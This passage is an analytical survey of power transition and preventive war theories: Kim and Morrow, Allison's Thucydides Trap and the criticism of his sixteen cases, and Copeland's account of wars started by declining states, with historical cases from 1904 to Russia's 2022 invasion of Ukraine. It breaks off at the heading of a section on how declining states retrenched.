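Kim and Morrow have a more basic objection to Organski's account, in which a challenger grows for decades under rules it dislikes until it is strong enough to overturn them. They argue that a state should press for changes whenever it expects to gain from doing so, and that its rival, seeing the balance move, should concede a little at a time. Grievances would then never accumulate into a cause for a major war. Parity would not be special either, because a foreseeable shift should have the same effect on a state's demands whether it takes the state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's strength.

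In their model, war depends on how the two sides evaluate its changing risks. A rising state is more willing to fight if it is more inclined to take risks, is less satisfied with the status quo, or expects smaller losses from war. These results hold for typical values of the model's variables, but some fail when the rising state is almost fully satisfied or extremely dissatisfied.

An invented example shows why attitudes to risk matter. Two equally powerful states dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would destroy a tenth of it. If both are neutral toward risk, each values a war at 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and an even split satisfies both. Now suppose one state likes risk and values any outcome by its square, so half the prize is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. It values a war at 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405, the same as receiving about 0.64 of the prize for certain. Its opponent still insists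 on 0.45, so no split satisfies both. The states go to war even though power is equal and nobody expects it to shift.

Kim and Morrow raise another difficulty for Organski and Kugler's theory, which was meant to explain the largest wars. They point out that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. If both sides knew that accumulated grievances would lead to such a war, the prospect should deter them. Kim and Morrow conclude that shifts in power cause small wars, some of which grow when other powers join in. The Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, the First World War with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland.

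Wars tend to last once several powers are fighting, for four reasons that Kim and Morrow take from the historian Geoffrey Blainey: the two coalitions are more evenly matched, neither is likely to win on every front, the members of each find it hard to agree on terms, and no strong outsider is left to threaten intervention. A war spreads this far only if one issue matters to all the great powers or a set of linked disputes draws them in one after another. If this is right, many pairs of states fought each other in the world wars because of their allies' quarrels, and whether one had recently overtaken the other may have mattered little.

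The emphasis on the expected damage of war also conflicts with a claim in *The War Ledger* that nuclear weapons make less difference to war and peace than people usually assume. By Kim and Morrow's reasoning, they should make a large difference because they raise the expected damage of any war that might involve them. The 1989 table runs to 1980, so some of its peaceful cases may be due more to nuclear weapons than to the distribution of power.

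But gradual concession also has limits, as Fearon and Powell later showed with their models. Kim and Morrow's argument holds best for slow, limited shifts in power, and it gives good reason to expect that most such shifts will pass without war.

DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, assessed power transition research by the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scholars may protect a research programme's core assumptions by revising its lesser hypotheses, but that the revisions should lead to new predictions that prove correct. If they only explain away failures, the programme is degenerating. DiCicco and Levy judged that power transition research had generally made progress, and gave Lemke's multiple hierarchy model as an example. They saw signs of degeneration in the research on when the wars begin, who starts them and why the two sides fight.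 Organski's shift from placing war before the overtaking to placing it after is the sort of change they meant. A version of the theory that allowed either side to attack, before or after parity, would fit nearly every war between near-equals. For the same reason, it would not help a declining government judge whether its rival or its own fear was the greater danger.

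## Allison's Thucydides Trap and its critics

Presidents and journalists now quote the version of this argument called the "Thucydides Trap", a phrase that the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison popularised in the early 2010s. It refers to the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Allison took the name from the Greek historian Thucydides, who wrote that Athens's growing power frightened Sparta into war. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison looked at sixteen such rivalries over five hundred years, found that twelve had ended in war, and asked whether the United States and China would go the same way.

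Allison's argument is simpler than Organski's. *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) discusses a book by the political scientist Steve Chan that criticises both arguments. In his reply to the reviewers, Chan points out that Allison considers only the change in power, not the rising state's dissatisfaction, and does not say which side is more likely to attack. One reviewer, Tadeusz Kugler, complains that Allison has rebranded nearly seventy years of research without citing it.

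### Sixteen rivalries

Allison ran the project from Harvard's Belfer Center, which he directed. According to the center's *Resources and Methodology*, his team looked for every instance since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. They noted the rivalries that general histories and political science surveys identify, then checked each one against the leading accounts. Where historians disagreed significantly, the team followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. A power counted as ruling if it led in a region, as the Habsburgs did in sixteenth-century Europe, or in one domain, as Britain did at sea. An outcome counted as war if the fighting killed at least 1,000 people a year.

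Four of the sixteen rivalries ended without war: Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France with a reunified Germany since the 1990s. Portugal and Spain ended their rivalry by treaty in 1494, slightly before the stated starting date.

The Belfer Center also says that six of the 95 interstate wars since 1816, or about 6%, meet its criteria of a rising power threatening to displace a major ruling one. Allison's warning rests instead on the share of such rivalries that ended in war, which is 75%.

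Allison's list of cases has changed over time. MacDougall (2017), in a review essay also titled *Destined for War*, found that Allison cited eleven wars in fifteen cases between 2012 and 2014, and twelve in sixteen from 2015. The book kept the later totals but replaced one peaceful case with another. The project's website listed fourteen more rivalries that the team might add, seven of which had led to war.

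### Who began the wars

Chan notes that both ruling and rising states started wars on the list, but that Allison never systematically listed who started each one. Readers can usually tell from the summaries in the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), and the last column of this table follows them.

| War | Ruling power | Rising power | Who began the fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habsburg–Valois Wars, 1519–59 | France | Habsburgs | Ruling: France pushed its allies to invade Habsburg lands |
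| Ottoman–Habsburg wars, from 1526 | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Rising: the Ottomans attacked Hungary, then besieged Vienna |
| Thirty Years' War, Swedish part, 1630–48 | Habsburgs | Sweden | Rising: Sweden attacked in northern Germany |
| Anglo-Dutch Wars, 1652–74 | Dutch Republic | England | Rising: England declared war after a confrontation at sea |
| Four wars between 1689 and 1763 | France | Great Britain | Unclear |
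| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, 1792–1815 | Great Britain | France | Unclear: France first attacked Austria, and Britain then joined a coalition against France |
| Crimean War, 1853–56 | France and Britain | Russia | Ruling: both declared war on Russia, which was already fighting the Ottomans |
| Franco-Prussian War, 1870–71 | France | Germany (Prussia) | Ruling: France declared war after Prussian provocation |
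| Sino-Japanese War, 1894–95, and Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | China and Russia | Japan | Rising: Japan attacked the Russian fleet in 1904 (1894 is less clear) |
| First World War, 1914–18 | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | Rising: Germany declared war on Russia and France |
| Second World War in Europe, 1939–45 | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | Rising: Germany invaded Poland, and later the Soviet Union |
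| Second World War in the Pacific, 1941–45 | United States | Japan | Rising: Japan attacked Pearl Harbor |

The rising power began seven of the twelve wars and the ruling power began three. It is unclear who began the other two. If the ruling power is always the declining one, declining states struck first in 3 of the 16 rivalries (19%), or in 5 (31%) if they also began the two unclear wars. Both rates are much lower than the 75% of rivalries that ended in war.

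These counts are rough. Britain and France declared war first in 1939, but Germany had already invaded Poland. France, the ruling power, began the war of 1870, but the Prussian chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, wanted the war and provoked France into it. Sometimes the rising side is also the one that fears the future. Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden attacked after the Habsburgs planned a Baltic fleet that alarmed him, and Germany feared Russia's growth in 1914.

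### Japan in 1904

The Russo-Japanese War shows that the labels can be misleading. Japan's national product almost tripled between 1885 and 1899. It defeated China in 1895 and gained territory in southern Manchuria, but Russia, France and Germany forced it to give the territory up. Over the next ten years Japan expanded its army personnel ninefold and its navy's almost threefold, and in 1902 it allied with Britain. Russia had troops in Manchuria, and when Japan could not negotiate their withdrawal, it attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in February 1904.

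In 1904 Russia was completing the Trans-Siberian Railway, which would let it send troops to the Pacific coast far more easily. The Japanese emperor feared that Russia would use the line to intervene in Korea and perhaps invade Japan. Japan was gaining on Russia in the long run, but could expect the balance in Manchuria to turn against it once the line was working. A researcher who measured power by national output would therefore classify Japan as rising, while one who counted the troops each side could supply in Manchuria might classify it as about to decline.

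The timing fits a preventive motive. Japan's forces were growing fast, and a state in that position can usually gain by waiting, so its decision to attack suggests that it expected Russian strength in the region to grow even faster. However, the Belfer Center describes Japanese fear of the railway in the years before the war with China and does not connect it with the decision of 1904, which it attributes to Japan's humiliation in 1895, its fear of Russian containment and the failed talks over Manchuria. Japan's build-up and its British alliance could also explain why it was ready to fight in 1904 and not before. The railway is a plausible reason for the timing, but to show that it was a necessary cause, a historian would need evidence that Japan's leaders would have waited without it.

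Under either interpretation, this was not a war that a ruling power started out of fear. If Japan attacked because of the railway, the supposedly rising power acted before its chances got worse. If not, Japan was a challenger that attacked when it felt strong enough, much as Organski would expect. Russia's concern about Japan still mattered, because it led to the intervention of 1895 and so to Japanese rearmament.

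Chan doubts that the case belongs on the list. In *Thucydides' Trap* (2019), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, he describes the war as one between two rising powers. The same attack can therefore count as a rising power's challenge, a preventive war or a war outside the theory altogether, depending on how the researcher measures power and over how many years.

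### A list that others have not reproduced

The Belfer Center argues that selection bias does not arise, because its team tried to include every case rather than take a sample. This defence works only if other researchers following the same rule would produce the same list. But the team uses "rise" and "rule" "as conventionally defined", and acknowledges that there is no agreed way to measure national power.

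Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, objects that Allison leaves almost every important word undefined. A reader cannot tell whether a 20% reduction in the gap between two economies would qualify if it took ten, twenty or fifty years. The choice of cases is also inconsistent. The list includes Germany's recent rise to leadership in Europe, even though Britain and France were its allies, but omits the United States' replacement of France as the leading outside power in Indochina.

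Graduate students and faculty at New York University tried to replicate the project in a study last updated in September 2025. They say they used Harvard's research question, hypothesis, variables, methodology and literature, yet they found 21 cases instead of 16. They then removed three that they considered mainly religious or dynastic and of little relevance to the United States and China. By their count, 12 of the remaining 18 led to war (67%). When they removed two cases of the same kind from Harvard's list, 10 of the remaining 14 had led to war (71%).

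The rate of war is similar, which gives Allison some support. But two teams using the same literature disagreed on at least five cases, so the list can hardly be the complete set that the Belfer Center's defence requires. The exclusions are also debatable. The NYU team dropped the long rivalry between France and Britain, much of which concerned trade and colonies. When they recalculated Harvard's figure, they kept Sweden's war against the Habsburgs, for which Gustavus Adolphus raised money as the champion of the Protestants.

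Chan's complaint is that many peaceful cases are missing. If Germany's peaceful overtaking of Britain and France counts, he asks, why not China's overtaking of Britain, France, Russia and Japan, or Japan's earlier overtaking of Britain, France and the Soviet Union? Adding these seven pairs would reduce the rate to 12 wars in 23 cases, or 52%. He names missing wars as well, such as the one between Prussia and Austria in 1866, which would raise it again slightly. (He also listed the Crimean War as missing, and later corrected the mistake.)

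| List of cases | Cases | Wars | Share with war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2012–14 | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| Allison, 2015 and 2017 | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| The same, without the two cases that NYU removed | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| NYU, after exclusions | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Allison's sixteen and the fourteen candidates | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| Allison's sixteen and Chan's seven peaceful overtakings | 23 | 12 | 52% |
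| Cases since 1950, including candidates | 7 | 1 | 14% |

Hanania calculated the figures for the thirty cases and for those since 1950. He argues only that, without clearer definitions, nobody can decide whether the fourteen candidates belong on the list. The rate of war is above half in every list that covers the whole five centuries, so the critics have not shown that war was rare in rivalries like these.

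Critics have better grounds for doubting what the rate applies to. Hanania argues that whether one state "threatens to displace" another depends partly on what the two governments want, so the list consists of states that were already antagonists. He compares this to finding the most aggressive people in a bar, seeing how often they fight, and using the result to predict fights between any two strong people. Japan's economic rise after the Second World War brought no military challenge to the United States, so it would not count as a trap. Even if the 75% rate were accurate, it would therefore describe how often hostile rivalries led to war, not how likely an economic shift was to produce the hostility.

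### Other causes and missing comparisons

Allison relates one cause, a rapid shift in power, to one outcome, war. Hanania thinks the most important thing Allison leaves out may be time, since so much has changed in five centuries. International relations theorists emphasise nuclear weapons, but Hanania regards them as only one possible explanation, alongside changes such as greater wealth, secularisation and faster communication between leaders. If the true rate of war were still 75%, seven cases would include at most one war only about 0.1% of the time. If the seven cases belong on the list, it is hard to believe that the old rate still applies.

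The NYU team also conclude that direct war between great powers has become less likely, partly because of nuclear deterrence, trade and better information. But their most recent period has only two cases, both peaceful. If 75% of cases still led to war, two peaceful outcomes in a row would happen about 6% of the time, so their count is much weaker evidence than Hanania's. Neither count shows which change mattered, because nuclear weapons, closer trade and satellite surveillance all arrived within a few decades of one another.

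Alliances and domestic politics can cause a war whether or not power is shifting, and Chan adds that wars can themselves shift power. Prussia's population was a third of France's in 1820 and almost four-fifths by 1870, after the annexations of the 1860s. Prussia's earlier wars had partly caused the shift that alarmed France.

In his review of Chan's book for DiCicco and colleagues, Levy says Allison mischaracterises the First World War as a struggle between Britain and Germany, although their naval race was basically over by 1912. He also thinks the peaceful transition from Britain to the United States is a problem for Allison but not for Organski, whose theory can explain it by American satisfaction with the existing order. He adds that contests for a region may follow a different pattern from contests for world leadership, and cites William Thompson's observation that Allison mixes the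 two.

Allison also does not compare his sixteen cases with similar rivalries in which the balance of power was steady. Chan points out that dominant states have often attacked weak or declining ones, as when Britain and France attacked China in the Opium Wars. Allison mostly leaves such wars out, so one cannot tell from his cases whether a rising challenger is more dangerous than a dominant state facing a weak one.

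### What is left of the 75%

If Allison's sixteen cases were a random sample, an exact 95% confidence interval for the rate of war would run from about 48% to 93%. Hanania writes that anyone who accepted Allison's method could be more than 95% certain that the chance of war was above half. That is true only of a one-sided test. If the real rate were 50%, twelve or more wars in sixteen cases would occur about 3.8% of the time, but a result at least that lopsided in either direction would occur about 7.7% of the time.

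The sixteen cases are not a random sample. They are also not independent, because two of them come from the Second World War and Germany is the rising power in three of the twelve that led to war. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the interval suggests, and there is no formula for how much larger.

Allison has accepted part of this criticism. In an appendix to his book, which Hanania quotes, he agrees that the data set is too small to support claims about laws or regularities. He says he wanted to explore a phenomenon, not "to propose iron laws or create a data set for ...". He also denies that war is inevitable, and his book discusses ways to avoid it. But in CNA's *Xi’s ‘Thucydides’ Trap’ warning during summit with Trump revives debate*, from May 2026, he says it would not be wrong to call war likely.

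This reply answers critics who accuse Allison of fatalism, but it does not defend his forecast, because "likely" is also a claim about probability. He wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2015 that, "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not" between the United States and China. Because he bases that judgement on how often past rivalries ended in war, he cannot exempt the count from statistical standards. Hanania observes that sixteen cases could be informative if a researcher had chosen them well, so the small sample is not the main problem.

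The 75% figure is best treated as a description of Allison's list. In his cases, hostile great powers often fought while the balance of power between them was changing, but not always. A government in 1900 that faced a hostile rival of about equal strength would have had good reason to worry. The figure is a poor guide to relations between nuclear powers, and it does not apply to the many power shifts that never produce a serious rivalry.

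The individual histories may be more useful than the overall count, but MacDougall notes that they suggest conflicting policies. Britain gave way to the United States, while the United States opposed the Soviet Union by every means short of direct attack, and neither rivalry ended in war. He recommends comparing each case in detail with the present. He also suggests asking whether each side achieved its aims, since the war of 1870 helped Bismarck to unify Germany. A rising state that expects to win may choose war deliberately rather than be trapped into it.

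### What Thucydides wrote about Sparta

In Allison's paraphrase, the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta "made war inevitable". Chan quotes a translation in which the growth of Athenian power was the "truest cause" of the war, though the least spoken of, and fear "forced" the Spartans to fight. In both versions, the motive for war lies with Sparta, the declining power. On that reading, the Peloponnesian War would be a preventive war, better explained by Sparta's anxiety than by Athens's ambition.

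Critics object that this is one sentence from a long history. Ayşe Zarakol, another contributor to the roundtable, says that Thucydides's account looks structural (driven by the balance of power between states) only to readers who rely on that one sentence. She thinks Allison has attached a famous name to his own argument to make it look timeless. Chan finds several routes to war in the narrative, and emphasises envy, anger and arrogance as well as fear.

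Allies and deliberate choices are prominent in Thucydides's first book. Corinth, an ally of Sparta, quarrelled with Corcyra, which then won the support of Athens. The Corinthians urged Sparta to act and hinted that they might look for other allies if it did not. The Spartan king Archidamus advised delay, so that Sparta could collect money and ships while it negotiated, but the assembly voted that Athens had broken the peace. Sparta may therefore have feared losing its allies as much as it feared Athens's growth. Archidamus's advice also shows that a state worried about a rival can have reasons to wait, if it can use the time to strengthen itself.

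None of this disproves the remark about fear. Thucydides may have meant that disputes over allies triggered the war and that Spartan fear made them so hard to settle. Yuan-kang Wang, who defends Allison in the roundtable, says the analogy is meant to draw attention to a lasting feature of international politics and doesn't require casting China as Athens and the United States as Sparta. But the original case is poor evidence for a general pattern. Chan notes that historians disagree about whether Athens and its allies were gaining on Sparta's coalition on the eve of the war.

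### Xi Jinping's use of the phrase

The phrase "Thucydides Trap" has become part of diplomacy between China and the United States. China's president, Xi Jinping, used it in an interview in 2014. At a summit in Beijing on 14 May 2026, he asked whether the two countries could overcome the trap and establish a new model for relations between great powers. On 24 September, he told Donald Trump at the White House that they could overcome it, according to Reporter.gr's *Η σημασία της υπέρβασης της «Παγίδας του Θουκυδίδη»* (2026). He attached conditions, including regular talks between the two armed forces and better ways to prevent crises, according to Digi24's *Întâlnirea Xi-Trump la Casa Albă*.

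Xi's remarks show that Allison's idea has political influence, but they are not evidence that it is true. A leader who talks of avoiding the trap may be expressing a real fear of war, or may be asking the other side to make room for his country. Chan argues that policymakers sometimes use such concepts as rhetoric to support policies they already prefer. He also warns that if leaders in Beijing and Washington believe that a power transition leads to war, they may act to prevent or hasten the transition, and so cause the war they expected.

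## Copeland's theory and the wars attributed to fear of decline

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that major wars begin when the strongest military power expects to decline and acts while it can still win. Organski usually expected the challenger to attack, and Allison does not say which side is more likely to do so. Copeland also differs from Organski in defining the dominant state as the one with the strongest armed forces, even if it is well behind a rival in everything else.

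### When decline makes risks worth taking

Copeland calls his argument dynamic differentials theory, because it concerns the gaps in power between states and how those gaps change. He distinguishes military, economic and potential power, the last meaning resources such as population, land and raw materials that a state could eventually turn into wealth and arms. A state that leads in all three can respond to a rival's growth by arming faster. A state that leads only in military power cannot keep its lead for long if the rival decides to compete, so Copeland expects it to take greater risks.

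Wikisum's *Copeland*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, lists five policies open to a declining state, from hardest to softest: starting a war, starting a crisis, deterring or containing the rival, doing nothing, and accommodating it. The government picks whichever gives the state the best chance of survival. It has to estimate how far the state will otherwise decline, how likely that decline is, and whether the rival will attack once it is stronger. It also has to judge whether a hard policy would halt the decline and how much that policy would raise the risk of a major war that neither side intended.

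Suppose a declining state has a 75% chance of surviving a war today. If it waits, there is a 50% chance that its rival will attack later, and the state would then have only a 40% chance of surviving. It could also force a crisis over the rival's growth, with a 30% risk of immediate war. The table gives its overall chance of survival under each policy, first with these figures and then with one of them changed.

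| Invented figures | Attack now | Wait | Force a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline is deep and certain, and a crisis cannot stop it | 75% | 70% | 71.5% |
| Decline is shallower (60% chance of surviving a later war) | 75% | 80% | 78.5% |
| There is an even chance that the decline never happens | 75% | 85% | 82% |
| Decline is deep, but a crisis that stays peaceful ends the danger | 75% | 70% | 92.5% |

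The state should attack only in the first row, and the margin there is narrow. If the decline is shallower or less certain, it should wait. If a crisis could remove the danger, forcing one is much safer than attacking, even at a 30% risk of war. Whether a crisis could do so depends largely on where the rival's growth comes from, because threats might make a rival give up an alliance or a base but will not shrink its population.

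In Copeland's theory, a declining state may want a major war and either attack directly or stage a crisis as a pretext. Some major wars start instead when a declining state gambles that provoking a crisis will win concessions, then fights because the rival refuses and backing down looks worse.

Copeland's prediction also depends on the number of great powers. When there are several, he expects a declining state to start a major war only if it is much stronger than each of the others individually. An attack on one could draw in the rest, and even a victory could leave it too weak to face those that stayed out. When there are only two, no third state is strong enough to exploit the attacker's losses. Levy, drawing on Copeland, adds that a declining state can find allies more easily when there are several great powers, which gives it another reason to wait.

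None of the variables in the notes is a concession by the rising state. They may explain why a government is afraid, but not why the rising state cannot prevent war by offering concessions, which is Fearon's question.

Copeland's main cases come from the twentieth century. He claims that Germany caused both world wars because its leaders feared Russia's growth, and that the United States took a hard line after 1945 because it expected the Soviet Union to gain on it. He traces the crises over Berlin and Cuba to similar fears in Moscow or Washington. He also applies the theory to earlier contests between two leading powers (Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, France and the Habsburgs) and to wars among several (the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV, the Seven Years' War and the Napoleonic Wars). Copeland finds the same pattern under very different leaders and forms of government. But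 only the Cold War cases ended without a major war, so most of his evidence cannot show how often dominant states decline peacefully.

### Germany in 1914

Germany had perhaps the best army in Europe in 1914, but Russia had more than twice as many people and was due to finish reforming its army and modernising its railways by 1917. The railways alarmed German planners, who intended to defeat France first and then turn east. That plan could work only if Russian troops were slow to reach the frontier. Levy notes that German military leaders were confident of beating Russia alone for years to come. They feared that by 1917 they could no longer beat Russia and France together, a concern that a comparison of only Germany and Russia would miss.

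Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, said in 1912 that he believed war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, wrote in a later note that Moltke told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years, and urged a preventive war before then. German officers also thought the moment was favourable because the French army was still adjusting to a longer term of service and German howitzers were better than French or Russian ones.

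Other German leaders shared Bethmann-Hollweg's wish for Russia to mobilise first. Levy's 1987 article quotes Admiral Georg von Müller, who suggested an ultimatum that would "unleash the war with right on our side", and Moltke came to agree that the attack had to come from the Slavs. According to Wikisum's summary, Copeland concludes that Germany deliberately provoked a crisis that would lead to war with Russia and make Russia look responsible.

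However, Fearon thinks that early in the crisis the German government hoped Russia would back down, and a government with that hope would also have waited to see whether Russia mobilised. The sequence of events fits both accounts, so historians have to rely on what the leaders told one another. Moltke's remarks are good evidence that he wanted a war, but weaker evidence about Bethmann-Hollweg, who had the greater say in how Germany handled the crisis.

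Generals had recommended preventive war before. Moltke's uncle, who had held the same post, urged action against France in 1867 and against Russia in 1887, but neither attack took place in those years. Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. A general's advice therefore proves little about why a war began unless the government acted on it for the same reason. Moltke's remark also does not explain why Germany fought in 1914 but not in 1912, when he already thought that sooner was better.

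Vasquez (2014), in *Was the first world war a preventive war?*, objects more broadly to scholars who call a war preventive if anyone in the state that started it had a preventive motive. He would use the term only if fear of decline was the primary cause and any other causes were clearly subordinate. He applies this standard to individual German decision-makers in the summer of 1914, then considers a different explanation based on Austria-Hungary's role. Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia did not arise from German fear of Russia.

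Germany also had domestic motives for war. The historian V. R. Berghahn, whom Levy quotes, writes that Germany's rulers feared disorder at home as well as defeat abroad and saw an offensive war as the only way out. The historian Fritz Fischer held that Germany was guilty of aggression. He called a war preventive only if the target had really intended to attack within a few years, and he thought Russia had not. Levy considers this definition self-serving because it treats a war fought from exaggerated fear as if fear had played no part.

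Vasquez's standard helps classify the war, but a war that fails it may still have depended on fear of decline. It matters more whether Germany would have backed Austria so firmly if Russia had not been growing stronger. The documents make it likely that fear of how strong Russia would be by 1917 increased Germany's willingness to risk war, but they do not show that Germany would have fought in 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo and Austria's wish to crush Serbia.

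Russia's behaviour is also hard to explain. If it was going to be much stronger by 1917, it had good reason to avoid a war in 1914, and Levy asks why it chose confrontation over delay. He suggests that one side may have misjudged the balance, that the two governments may have looked at different kinds of military power, or that domestic politics decided the matter. Copeland's account of German motives cannot settle this question. If Germany's leaders needed Russia to mobilise first, their fear alone was not enough to give them the war they wanted. The bargaining model does not easily explain Russia's choice either, because a rising state should be willing to concede a great deal to get through its years of weakness. Russian leaders may have believed that abandoning Serbia would permanently weaken their influence in the Balkans, in which case both sides feared the consequences of waiting.

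### Germany and Japan in 1941

Copeland gives a similar explanation for Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941. The Soviet Union had far more land, people and raw materials than Germany, and Stalin had industrialised it quickly during the 1930s. The threat therefore came mainly from Soviet economic and potential power, whereas Moltke had worried about Russia's army and railways. The Red Army was still recovering from Stalin's purge of its officers, so an early attack seemed to offer a good chance of victory.

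Ideology is a stronger competing explanation here than in 1914. Hitler had written in the 1920s, before Stalin's industrial drive, that Germany should take land for settlement in the east. He also regarded the war as a struggle against Bolshevism and the Jews. German plans to settle the conquered territory and starve millions of its inhabitants went far beyond what was needed to halt a rival's growth. The two explanations overlap, since Hitler believed Germany would decline without the land. But he would probably have wanted the land even if the Soviet Union had been getting weaker. Fear of Soviet growth may therefore explain the timing of the attack better than its purpose.

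In a commentary published alongside Levy's in 2011, Copeland argues that Japanese leaders attacked the United States because they expected economic and military decline. In his account, the restrictive trade policies of the Depression threatened Japan's supply of resources. Levy also describes Japanese leaders as most worried about shortages and their inability to keep up with American economic power.

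Japan was much weaker than the United States, so the case fits poorly with a theory about dominant states. Levy calls it an important exception to the rule that weak states rarely fight preventive wars against stronger ones. He suggests a psychological explanation, that people tend to take larger risks when all their options look like losses. Japanese leaders may have preferred a war they would probably lose to a decline they considered certain.

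Conquest is the main alternative explanation. Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and had moved troops into Indochina. The United States restricted trade, eventually including oil, largely in response. Japan could have eased its shortage by giving up some of its conquests, so its own policy partly caused the decline it feared. The fear may also have been mutual. Levy suggested in 1987 that Japan may have attacked partly to secure its regional superiority before the chance passed, while the United States may have applied pressure partly to protect its global position from Japan's expansion.

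### Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, has applied the theory to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In *Putin's Preventive War* (2025), he argues that Russia invaded at least partly to stop Ukraine from joining NATO.

Posen begins with what should be true if Russia's war in Ukraine was preventive. Russia's foreign policy establishment as a whole, not just Putin, should have regarded Ukrainian membership of NATO as a threat, and Russia should have tried to prevent it by other means. The fear should have had some basis, membership should have been a real prospect, and the chance to stop it by force should have been closing. In extracts published by Russia Matters, Posen says the evidence supports each of these points. He emphasises that membership would have given Russia a new NATO neighbour along nearly 2,300 kilometres of land and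 sea border.

In an interview on The International Security Podcast (*Putin's Preventive War*, 2025), Posen explains why such a border might matter to a nuclear power. Russian officers have worried since the Kosovo War of 1999 that the United States could use precise conventional weapons to destroy an enemy's command centres. NATO forces in Ukraine would be close to some of the radars that warn Russia of missile attack. Posen also thinks Ukraine was closer to membership than it seemed. NATO never gave it a Membership Action Plan, the programme that prepares candidates to join, but in his view NATO and Ukraine had already done, or were doing, everything such a plan involves.

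Critics deny that Ukraine was close to joining NATO. Goldgeier and Taylor (2025), in *NATO Did Not Cause Putin's Imperial War*, point out that France and Germany blocked a membership action plan in 2008, and that no American president pushed for one again before the invasion. NATO leaders declared in 2008 that Ukraine would join one day, but Olaf Scholz, the German chancellor, told Putin shortly before the invasion that it would not happen in the next thirty years. Goldgeier and Taylor regard NATO's military aid as a way of helping Ukraine defend itself without joining.

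They also doubt that Russia feared an attack. By 2014 the United States had withdrawn 80% of its troops and all of its main battle tanks from Europe, and Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons. They argue that Putin did not accept Ukraine as a separate nation and wanted to control it, and that he chose war when everything else had failed, expecting an easy victory.

In *Plan Z*, Hughes (2023) identifies four points on which security and non-security explanations of Russia's invasion of Ukraine predict different things, and finds the evidence on each hard to reconcile with a mainly security motive. He also quotes Sergei Karaganov, a former adviser to Putin, who wrote before the invasion that NATO was not an immediate threat and that invading would be "simply senseless". Afterwards, Karaganov said the war had been inevitable. His change of mind is a reason to give more weight to what Russian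 experts said before the war than to what they have said since.

Posen objects that nationalism is too constant to explain the war. A permanent longing for Ukraine should have led Russia to act whenever conditions were good, and he applies this reasoning to 2014. But he concedes that preventive war theory cannot explain the exact date of a war either. He also treats the theory as valid and uses it to interpret incomplete facts, so his article should not count as a test of it.

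The two explanations can be combined. Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, said that Putin expected military action to become more difficult with time. This could be true whether he feared NATO or simply wanted to rule Ukraine, because a government bent on conquest also has reason to attack before its target grows stronger. There is stronger evidence that Putin thought he was losing his chance to control Ukraine than that he feared an attack by NATO.

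Russia's motive still matters for ending the war. Posen argues that if Russia mainly wanted security, keeping Ukraine out of NATO could be part of a settlement. In their exchange with Posen, *Correspondence* (2026), Goldgeier and Taylor say that Putin reportedly rejected such deals at the start of the war and again in 2025. If the reports are accurate, they count against security as the main motive, though not conclusively, because Putin might have doubted that a promise to exclude Ukraine would last.

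### Which shifts are most dangerous

Declining states have feared several kinds of power, and Levy says researchers have not established which kind is most likely to lead to preventive war. In the 1930s, Britain worried most about German aircraft and France about the German army. In 1904, Japan feared Russia's Far Eastern fleet and the fortifications at Port Arthur as well as the railway. Levy therefore recommends that statistical studies measure military, economic and demographic power separately instead of combining them in one index.

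Copeland expects the danger of war to depend on the speed and permanence of a shift in power as well as its size. Speed matters partly because leaders cannot know how far a rival's growth will go, and they may take rapid growth as a sign that it will go far. Rapid growth also leaves them less time to arm, find allies or negotiate. The danger is greater if they expect the rival to exploit its new strength, for example because of an unresolved territorial dispute.

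A good chance of winning now strengthens the motive for preventive war, but only up to a point. Levy noted in 1987 that a state with an enormous military advantage faces no immediate threat from a weak but growing rival, so it has less reason to attack. On this reasoning, the motive should be strongest when the declining state is still likely to win but can see its advantage disappearing.

A declining state faces a deadline for attacking when its rival approaches one of the military thresholds that Levy considers especially dangerous. Nuclear weapons, for example, can make a rival far more dangerous to attack even if it remains much weaker overall. Israel bombed sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, before either country had acquired nuclear weapons.

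A threshold can also make a small attack seem enough. A government may hope to stop a weapons programme by destroying one building, whereas halting the growth of a population or an economy could require conquest. Levy says the decision should depend on how likely the strike is to work, how the rival would respond and how soon it could rebuild. If the rival could rebuild within a few years, the delay might not be worth the risk. Germany in 1914 faced a deadline of this kind, 1917, but it could not have stopped Russia's army and railway programmes with a single raid.

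These cases cannot show how often fear of decline leads to war, because scholars chose nearly all of them knowing that war had followed. Hughes observes that at least some analysts have described most large wars between states as preventive. Even if they were always right, a list of wars would leave out governments that did not attack a rival they saw gaining on them, such as Germany's when it faced Russia in 1887.

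## Declining states that did not strike

Most great powers that have lost economic rank since 1870 responded by doing less abroad. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) identifies eighteen cases of "acute relative decline", in which a great power lost its rank in shares of world output for at least five years. In eleven to fifteen of these cases (61–83%), the declining state retrenched, meaning that it cut its foreign commitments to match its reduced means. War broke out close to the change of rank in one to four cases (6–22%).

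### How they retrenched

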